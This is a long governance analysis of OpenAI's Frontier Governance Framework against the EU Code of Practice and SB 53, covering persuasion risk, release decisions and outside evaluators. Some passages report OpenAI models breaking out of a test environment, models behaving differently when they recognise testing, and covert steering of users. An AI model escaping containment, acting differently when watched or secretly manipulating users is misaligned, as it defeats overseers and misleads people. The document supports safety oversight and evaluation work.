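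It is unclear whether OpenAI has revised the FGF's tiers since May, though SB 53 would require it to publish a material change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on August 18 that it was rewriting the PF because it no longer fit the systems the company was building. The September system card still used the old definition of Critical. If the new PF includes a cyber level above Critical, OpenAI will have to add that level to the FGF as well to keep the two sets of thresholds consistent.

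## Harmful manipulation: dropped in 2025, required by the EU code

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the FGF's four risks without a table of tiers, and OpenAI writes far less about it there than about the other three. OpenAI tracked a similar risk, "persuasion", in the PF from December 2023 until April 2025, a few months before it signed the EU code, which requires it to assess manipulation.

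### The persuasion category of 2023

In the first version of the PF, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, model autonomy and persuasion. Persuasion covered the risks of convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, with model-generated content. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and OpenAI was mainly worried that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. It therefore defined most of the risk levels by the kind of human persuasion a model could match.

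| Level | What the model can match or do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human persuasion, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a random person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
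| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower after safeguards, so a High score in persuasion alone would have blocked release.

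OpenAI used the scale to rate GPT-4o in August 2024, comparing the model's political articles and chats with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated it just above the threshold for Medium. Its voice was less persuasive, with audio clips moving opinions 78% as much as human clips and spoken conversations 65% as much as human ones. For later models, including o1, OpenAI took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and human graders compared the models' replies with those of forum users. The models ranked at around the 80th to 90th percentile and stayed at Medium.

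These tests had weaknesses, since a grader can rate an argument as persuasive without changing their mind, and a single forum reply is a poor substitute for a long conversation. Still, by April 2025 OpenAI's scale was 16 months old, and the company had published results for several models.

### Why OpenAI removed it, and who objected

In the 2025 version of the PF, OpenAI tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they failed. The same sentence refers to the PF's definition of severe harm, so they most likely failed on severity. A stolen election could be a disaster for a country without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

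OpenAI did not make persuasion a "research category" either, though it did so for nuclear and radiological threats. In 2023 it had counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as part of persuasion. In 2025 it still mentioned social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards, both research categories.

OpenAI argued that many problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It listed several other ways in which it would deal with the risk:

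- its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, under which nobody may use its products to manipulate political views;
- usage policies against political campaigning and lobbying;
- investigations of misuse, including influence operations;
- research on how models persuade and relate to people, including the effects on emotional well-being;
- support for content provenance (technical records of where a piece of content came from), through an industry body and state bills in Florida and California.

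All of these could help, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back or add safeguards, which was the purpose of the old category.

Several critics told Goldman and Kahn that the removal was a mistake. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them.

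Bogen's concern fits the timing, because OpenAI's models had reached Medium, the highest level at which it could then release them. But OpenAI did not need to remove persuasion to keep releasing models, because the same update allowed it to release models rated High with sufficient safeguards.

Others were less critical. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, said terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the risk. The researcher added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack or cyberattack.

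The most detailed objection came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the first framework because other companies' frameworks lacked it. The post accepted that society must deal with ordinary persuasion, but argued that no social response could cope with a model whose persuasive ability was Critical. Mowshowitz also suspected that persuasion had failed the test that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, and thought the test was wrong for this risk because a model may persuade people not to reverse the harm.

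This argument is strong for a Critical model but weaker for current models, because their measured effects on opinion mostly fade within months. But a framework meant to prepare for future models should cover dangers that do not exist yet, so Mowshowitz seems right to argue for at least a research category.

The final EU Code of Practice, by contrast, makes assessing harmful manipulation compulsory. In April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament worried that the draft at the time had made it voluntary to test models for disinformation and threats to democracy.

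There is little sign that persuasion will return to the PF. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, Constantin attributed the decision to the evidence about Astra's cyber capability and a break-in by an unreleased model at another company, neither of which concerned persuasion. OpenAI has also updated the Model Spec, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

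### What the FGF says about manipulation

OpenAI discusses manipulation in three short passages of the FGF. The first is a definition that begins with words from the Code but omits much of what follows them.

| | Code of Practice | FGF |
|---|---|---|
| What the manipulation distorts | Human behavior or beliefs | Human behavior |
| Whom it targets | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | The public, in the examples given |
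| How it works | Persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people cannot detect it | Influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns |
| What it could damage | Democratic processes and fundamental rights | Public opinion and democratic processes |

If a model spent weeks of private conversation talking a finance minister into a disastrous decision, the Code would clearly cover it, since the minister is a high-stakes decision-maker. The case also fits the FGF's opening phrase, "strategic distortion of human behavior", but it looks nothing like the campaigns that OpenAI gives as examples. Those examples follow the word "including", so the definition is probably wide enough to cover it. But OpenAI copied the Code's wording almost completely for cyber offense and CBRN, so the shorter text on manipulation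 stands out.

In the second passage, OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offense and loss of control, but is "still in the early stages of developing an approach" for manipulation. This is a little surprising, since OpenAI had rated models for persuasion two years earlier.

The third passage appears where the tier table should be. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and adds that "this risk tier is subject to further research", although the page shows no tier.

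OpenAI's main reason for this is that monitoring and other system-level measures work better against manipulation than evaluating a model before release. It states this with varying confidence, writing in one passage that many of the risks "are best addressed" this way and in another that they "may be".

The reason also conflates evaluation, which measures how dangerous a model could be, with monitoring, which catches people who misuse it. OpenAI does both for cyberattacks, and it needs to know how well a model can hack even though it can ban hackers. Monitoring may well be the best defense against an influence operation, but OpenAI still needs to know how persuasive a model is to judge how much monitoring is enough.

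### Does the public text meet the Code?

California's SB 53 does not require OpenAI to have manipulation tiers, because manipulation could matter under the law only as a means to a harm that the statute lists. For example, if a model acting without meaningful human oversight tricked people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident, this might count as theft.

The Code of Practice is much more demanding. The argument that OpenAI falls short of it rests on three provisions in the text by Samwald and colleagues:

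1. Harmful manipulation is a "specified" systemic risk, so a signatory must identify and analyze it for every model the chapter covers.
2. The analysis must include state-of-the-art model evaluations and an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. Monitoring after release is a further requirement, not a replacement for these.
3. Measure 4.1 lets a signatory replace risk tiers with other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks that are *not* specified.

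The FGF contains no tiers and no estimate for manipulation, and in it OpenAI says it prefers monitoring to the evaluations that the Code requires. OpenAI's own procedure also has a gap, because it includes a review of the tiers for each risk and the published text has none for manipulation.

OpenAI's best reply is that the FGF is only a summary for EU purposes, and the stray phrase "this risk tier" suggests that the full framework may contain a tier for manipulation. If so, that could fully answer the complaint about tiers, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI kept this tier private when it published its tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem at least as sensitive.

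The reply is less convincing for the missing estimate. Although a summary can leave out the result of an estimate, the FGF names only three risks whose severity and probability OpenAI "currently" estimates, and manipulation is not one of them. If that list is accurate and complete, OpenAI was not estimating the risk of manipulation in May 2026, so a confidential annex could not supply the missing estimate.

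A second reply is that the science is too young. Researchers do know less about measuring manipulation than about measuring hacking, but Measure 4.1 has no exception for immature science, and the Code requires very little precision. An estimate can be qualitative, and one of the examples is a score such as "moderate". For risks with poor data, the Code invokes the precautionary principle.

OpenAI could also appeal to proportionality. Under the Code, the depth of an assessment should match the size of the risk, so a brief treatment might be enough if current models pose little danger of mass manipulation. This is probably the most promising defense, but OpenAI would first have to estimate the risk.

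Even for monitoring, the approach OpenAI prefers, the Code requires more than the FGF describes. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one. In the FGF, OpenAI lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations as its monitoring tools, and adds that it "may" seek help from outside experts.

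On the public evidence, then, OpenAI probably falls short on estimating the risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether it falls short on tiers.

### What AI can do to opinions in a test

OpenAI's view that monitoring works better than testing is partly a factual claim, and four recent experiments are relevant to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

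In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The researchers gave the stronger human persuaders large incentives, including a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters could choose the issues and research them in advance.

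| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

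The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Opinion change closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

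In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a professional fundraising firm. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

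The experiment matters to OpenAI's claim mainly because it shows that such a test is possible. It had a control group, human baselines and a clear measure of opinion change, and it tested two of OpenAI's own models, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, among other models. A developer could run much the same experiment on a model before releasing it.

OpenAI could also start with a cheaper test, automatically counting the checkable claims each new model makes per conversation, and run experiments with people only on models that score unusually high. It already combines quick tests and deeper checks this way in biology and cybersecurity. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Thirteen groups is a small sample, though, and the count could miss a model that persuades in some other way, such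 as by building an emotional bond.

On OpenAI's old persuasion scale, Medium meant typical human persuasion, so a model that beats champion debaters and professional canvassers is well above it. It isn't clear whether such a model would count as High, which meant as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", because OpenAI never specified how persuasive that is.

Provenance records, one of OpenAI's alternatives to the persuasion category, may help people recognize a fake video, but they probably won't make a chatbot much less persuasive to people who already know they're talking to one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in earlier research, labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

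### What happens in ordinary use

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic with a stranger, unlike people who use a chatbot to plan a trip. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this difference matters.

They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

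Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points, with an interval from 16.9 to 24.9. On a broader index of three questions, the effect of hidden persuasion was barely statistically significant, and the effect of the open conversation was about ten times as large.

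The hidden chatbot had few opportunities to influence users, since it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Exposure would have been lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to the service after five weeks. Brief mentions also had little effect, which Velez and colleagues estimated at about a fifth of the open conversation's, even after adjusting for the people the message never reached. The instruction had a commercial drawback too, because users in this group found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

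The gap between 1 and 21 points probably overstates the difference in lasting influence. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, and the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests most of it would fade. The hidden instruction was also deliberately restrained, and a company could go further by training a model to persuade. But the researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a high-profile election.

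This experiment gives OpenAI's position some support. A laboratory persuasion score would have greatly overestimated the hidden instruction's effect in daily life, and developers learn how often persuasion reaches people mainly by watching how they use a model. But Velez and colleagues still see a role for evaluations, and recommend that they measure both how often persuasive content reaches users and how well it works.

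A developer can estimate users' exposure to this kind of persuasion before release. The researchers replayed participants' earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on and counted how often the chatbot brought up basic income. The third of participants with the highest predicted rate went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest. They were no more persuaded, however, so the method does not predict opinion change.

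Velez and colleagues' experiment also reveals a gap in OpenAI's plan, because it involved a company that secretly steers its own users. Watching customers for misuse would not catch this, since the manipulation comes from the company's own model or instructions. In a real case from May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The researchers suggest independent audits, in which outsiders regularly give a chatbot the same prompts and look for changes in its political content.

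The FGF's examples mostly concern outsiders who use a model to run a campaign. They can start conversations on social media or messaging apps rather than wait for users to bring up politics. Neither team tested this situation. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues are closer to it, but a real target can stop replying after one message. OpenAI's monitoring is also likely to be most useful against these campaigns, since many accounts working together may leave a pattern that investigators can find.

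This evidence is enough for a rough estimate of the kind the Code requires. If 3 million voters in a close election used a chatbot with a hidden instruction, and it changed how one in a hundred of them voted, that would affect 30,000 votes. The true figure could easily be zero, and the chance that a major company would try this may be small. But OpenAI could at least describe the risk as "unlikely, with high impact", a format the Code accepts.

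### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the PF, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own counterpart, the Frontier Safety Framework. The new "critical capability level" describes a model that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, where the misuse could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google DeepMind reviews the case for its safety before an external launch.

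This definition shows that a developer can set a threshold for manipulation based on what a model can do. It gives no figure for a "substantial" change or "severe" harm, so it's unclear whether the threshold is a good one. But vagueness alone can't explain why OpenAI has no tier for manipulation, because OpenAI published a second CBRN tier that depends on "meaningful" help to novices, which is just as vague.

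OpenAI could now write more precise tiers than Google DeepMind's. The lowest might cover models no more persuasive than an ordinary person, and the next could start at the level of professional canvassers. A top tier might begin at twice the effect of the coached debaters, or about 19 points on the scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used. Current models moved opinion by about 14 points on that scale. The exact threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the tier would describe a capability, testers could measure it, and none of the models in those experiments would have reached it, as Measure 4.1 requires.

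## How OpenAI decides that a risk is acceptable, and who decides

A risk tier describes what a model can do. Before a release, OpenAI also has to judge the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains once its safeguards are working, and decide whether to accept it. The FGF sets out the steps of this decision but gives no number or rule for what counts as "acceptable".

### From tier to release

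The FGF spreads the procedure over several passages. Put in order, OpenAI:

1. places the model in a tier for each risk;
2. chooses safeguards that suit the model's capabilities and the way it will reach users;
3. estimates the residual risk from the scale and probability of harm, taking the safeguards into account;
4. allows a safety margin for error;
5. approves the model if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise adds safeguards or does not deploy it;
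6. records why the risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold".

The written conditions could be a valuable check. Suppose OpenAI releases a model in Cyber Tier 2 because the company can find and ban attackers within hours. That justification would fail if attackers learned to spread an operation over hundreds of innocent-looking accounts. If OpenAI writes down this condition before the release, its staff know what to watch for, and the problem is harder to explain away later. OpenAI does not promise in the FGF to publish the justification, but the EU Code of Practice requires it to be included in a report to the AI Office.

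In two episodes from 2026, OpenAI tightened safeguards before a release. It paused some internal Astra work in August, and it supplied a stricter variant of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests. Neither episode shows what OpenAI would do if no available safeguard were good enough.

### What the missing number means

Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a biological weapon. The model's safeguards stop 99% of them, and each of the other ten has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack. The residual risk of an attack is then about 0.1% a year. If OpenAI adds a margin by assuming the safeguards stop only 95%, fifty people get through and the estimated risk is about 0.5%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. But even with exact figures, a reader of the FGF could not tell whether OpenAI would release the model at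 0.1%, 0.5% or neither.

The Code does not set a number either. Under Measure 4.1, signatories choose their own criteria, but they must describe how they use their tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and justify why this keeps the risk acceptable. In the FGF, OpenAI says only that it will "review the risk tiers" when it assesses residual risk, and does not explain what difference it makes whether a model is in Tier 2 or Tier 3. The explanation may well be in the confidential framework.

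The public text is also narrower than the Code in three other ways:

- **Combined risk.** Samwald and colleagues require a judgment on each risk and on the overall risk. OpenAI mentions only a review for each category. Risks can make each other worse, as OpenAI recognizes in the PF, where it warns that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods could disable the safeguards against every other risk.
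- **Failing safeguards.** The Code's safety margin must allow for later gains in capability, for flawed tests and for safeguards that people get around. OpenAI's one example of a margin concerns doubt about a model's capability. It does not describe a margin for safeguards that work less well than expected.
- **Models already released.** Under Measure 4.2, a signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary. OpenAI says that it will not deploy a model whose risk is too high, but the FGF does not mention withdrawing one.

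The third gap matters most in practice, because many risks become clear only once millions of people use a model. OpenAI promises to investigate and contain incidents, which could include withdrawing a model, but it doesn't say so explicitly.

### Which safeguards go with which tier

The FGF does not link safeguards to tiers, which probably breaks neither the Code nor SB 53. Readers who want to know what a tier triggers have to turn to the PF, where OpenAI sets these requirements for models rated High:

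| Category | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

OpenAI can argue that its safeguards against misuse are good enough because users cannot get dangerous help, because monitors will stop them before they do too much harm, or because only trustworthy people have access. It must cover every plausible route to severe harm that it knows of. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard should reach. Staff compile the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the residual risk.

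This is much closer to a rule than anything in the FGF, although OpenAI does not publish the thresholds in the PF. The examples of evidence include how often expert testers break through, how long OpenAI takes to fix a known weakness, and how many accounts a tester can create without detection.

The Preparedness Framework (PF) of April 2025 lists no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had no such model at the time and expected to update the PF before it did. But it was still rewriting the PF in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI then discussed safeguards for Critical capabilities in its September 1 announcement, with sections on cyber abuse, alignment and monitoring. It therefore worked out much of its standard for the most dangerous models when it already had a model that might be Critical, which the PF was supposed to prevent.

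The PF also contains an exception that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if attackers can go elsewhere. The FGF has no such exception. If OpenAI used the one in the PF, it would still have to show the AI Office that the risk from its own model was acceptable.

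### Who makes the decision

The FGF states that a model "may be approved" but does not specify who approves it. Appendix B of the PF specifies who does.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. "OpenAI Leadership", which means the CEO, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation.

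The board's Safety and Security Committee, which the FGF places under the OpenAI Foundation, is above the CEO. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. These powers are the only formal check on the CEO in the procedure, but using them is optional, and the board doesn't have to approve a release in advance. The FGF itself mentions the committee only as a recipient of material changes to the framework.

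The split between OpenAI OpCo in California and OpenAI Ireland in the EU makes it less clear who decides. Appendix B does not mention the Irish company, whose directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. Neither document says whose view would prevail if those directors thought a model too dangerous for Europe after the CEO had approved it. As the provider in the EU, OpenAI Ireland would be legally responsible for a decision that the CEO makes under the PF.

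Measure 8.1 of the Code divides the work into four responsibilities. It also describes a way to assign them that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient, though signatories may choose another.

| Responsibility | Arrangement presumed sufficient | What OpenAI's public documents provide |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A board committee or a suitable independent body | The directors of OpenAI Ireland (FGF); the Safety and Security Committee (PF) |
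| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | The CEO or a designee accepts residual risk (PF); no executive in the FGF |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products | The Safety Advisory Group with the "safety organization leader" (PF) |
| Assurance: telling the board whether the process works | A party such as the head of internal audit | "Legal and compliance reviews", with nobody assigned to them (FGF) |

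OpenAI clearly assigns oversight to a named body, and it assigns ownership and support mainly through its Preparedness Framework. It does not assign assurance to anyone in particular. This is the most worrying omission, because an internal auditor could tell the board if staff skipped a test or leadership ignored a warning. The only independent audits OpenAI describes are of its security.

Neither document names an individual. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group, but that role rotates, so someone else may hold it now. Obsolete also reported that board member Zico Kolter had become chair of the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, when Altman was no longer on it.

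The staff who supply the evidence have also changed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. Specialists may well judge their own fields better this way, but someone still has to consider how the risks combine, and that task now seems to fall to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group.

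### What outside testers examined

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The Preparedness Framework similarly promises outside evaluations when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties, so a statement that OpenAI sometimes uses them may be enough to comply, though Californians would learn very little from it.

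Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, by contrast, a signatory "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators test the model for the systemic risk in question. This is not required only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory failed to find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, the signatory must treat the lack of outside testing as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

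OpenAI's practice in 2026 was better than the word "may" suggests:

- **GPT-5.6 Sol (July).** Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page records that the organization, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. It compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, which are versions saved during development.
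- **GPT-6 Astra (September).** Besides the work of Irregular and SecureBio, the system card by OpenAI has sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and on the institute's tests of how well people can monitor the model.
- **GPT-6.2 Astra (November).** SecureBio again tested biological capabilities, and received two variants of the model.

These tests cover much of what Appendix 3.5 requires. Harmful manipulation is another risk that needs outside evaluation, but none of the tests measured political persuasion.

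SecureBio also had only 15 weekdays between gaining access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example for most risks and methods, but doesn't require it. SecureBio may have needed less time because it had tested the previous model two months earlier. Still, three weeks is little time to design new experiments, and OpenAI had only four days to act on the final report.

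### Assessors inside the company

Tests of a nearly finished model come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Some risks depend on a company's procedures, which testers cannot observe through an external interface.

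After the incident, Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organizations for a pilot:

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
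| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; can sample checkpoints and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

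The pilot began one day before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so its findings could not have affected that release.

Apollo Research's terms show how much independence an assessor can negotiate. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo Research may tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo Research's right to explain its own limits an essential part of the pilot. These terms seem fairly strong, since OpenAI can withhold evidence but can't easily hide that it has done so.

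Critics object mainly to the limits on assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

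Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and its choice of partners but thought it did not meet Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. That seems right, since a team whose main audience is OpenAI's researchers may make models safer without giving outsiders an independent view of them.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a concern. Apollo Research's two reports in four months would meet the quarterly reporting recommendation, but a pilot of six weeks or four months is not a continuous assessment.

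Work by outside groups also depends on employees feeling free to cooperate. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that fear and unclear rules could "stymie AI safety work and weaken third-party accountability". The letter gives only their side, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. But the Code lists staff being comfortable raising concerns as a sign of a healthy risk culture, and the Safety Advisory Group can consider only the problems it knows about.

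### Judgment or fixed rules

OpenAI has some good reasons to rely on judgment. Test scores are an imperfect measure of risk, so a rule based on them can overstate or understate it. A strict requirement to pass all four biology tests would have left GPT-6 Astra below High, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI thought it needed. A published rule also gives developers a reason to focus on the test instead of safety.

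In 2023 OpenAI also tried requiring a model to score Medium or lower after safeguards. In 2025 it called its practice of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". A model that refuses every dangerous question will score very low on such a test, but an attacker who gets past the refusals can use its full abilities. OpenAI's newer approach of testing each safeguard separately is better, but the results are hard to reduce to one number.

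The main objection to relying on judgment is that the CEO, who decides whether to accept the risks, is also responsible for the company's commercial success and appoints the committee that advises on those risks. Outside experts usually advise that committee rather than the CEO directly. When a release is worth billions of dollars and competitors are close behind, people can interpret a standard as flexible as "acceptable" more loosely without acting in bad faith. That flexibility also makes the FGF hard to violate. Outsiders could catch OpenAI if it skipped the tests or the written justification, but they could hardly show that it had accepted too much risk.

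This second argument seems stronger the less people outside the company can check the result. The AI Office can check it because it receives the justification, but the Californian public can't.

Under the PF, OpenAI already sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. It could meet much of the objection, without giving up judgment, by publishing those thresholds before a release and the results afterward, omitting details that would help attackers. If the target were to stop 95% of expert attempts to extract dangerous biological advice and the safeguards stopped only 90%, the CEO could still approve the model but would have to explain why publicly.

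## What is reported about each model, and how its weights are protected

When OpenAI releases a new model, it must publish a report under SB 53, which can be short. Under the Code of Practice, it must also send the AI Office a much more detailed report, of which the public may see only a summary.

### Two reports for different readers

Under SB 53, as published by Public.Law, every frontier developer must give seven basic facts about a new model in a transparency report, and large developers must add four summaries about catastrophic risk. The European counterpart is the Safety and Security Model Report, whose contents Samwald and colleagues set out in five measures.

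| | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Everyone | The AI Office |
| Deadline | Before or at the release of a new or "substantially modified" model | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Basic facts | Website, a way to contact the developer, release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, general restrictions | Architecture, training method and data, actual and expected uses, versions, the principles the model should follow, system prompt |
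| Risk | Summaries of the assessments and their results | All relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, estimates of each risk |
| Decision to release | Other steps taken under the developer's framework | A detailed justification, the safety margins, the conditions that would undermine it, and how the decision was made |
| Outside experts | The extent of their involvement | Their available reports, or a justification for using none |
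| Security | Nothing specific | The attackers the developer plans for, and all its protections |
| Future plans | Nothing | How the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Only what national security law requires |

The random samples are useful because a score does not show why a model failed. For example, an official could read a few transcripts and notice that refusals had lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on unwritten laboratory knowledge, without relying on OpenAI's explanation.

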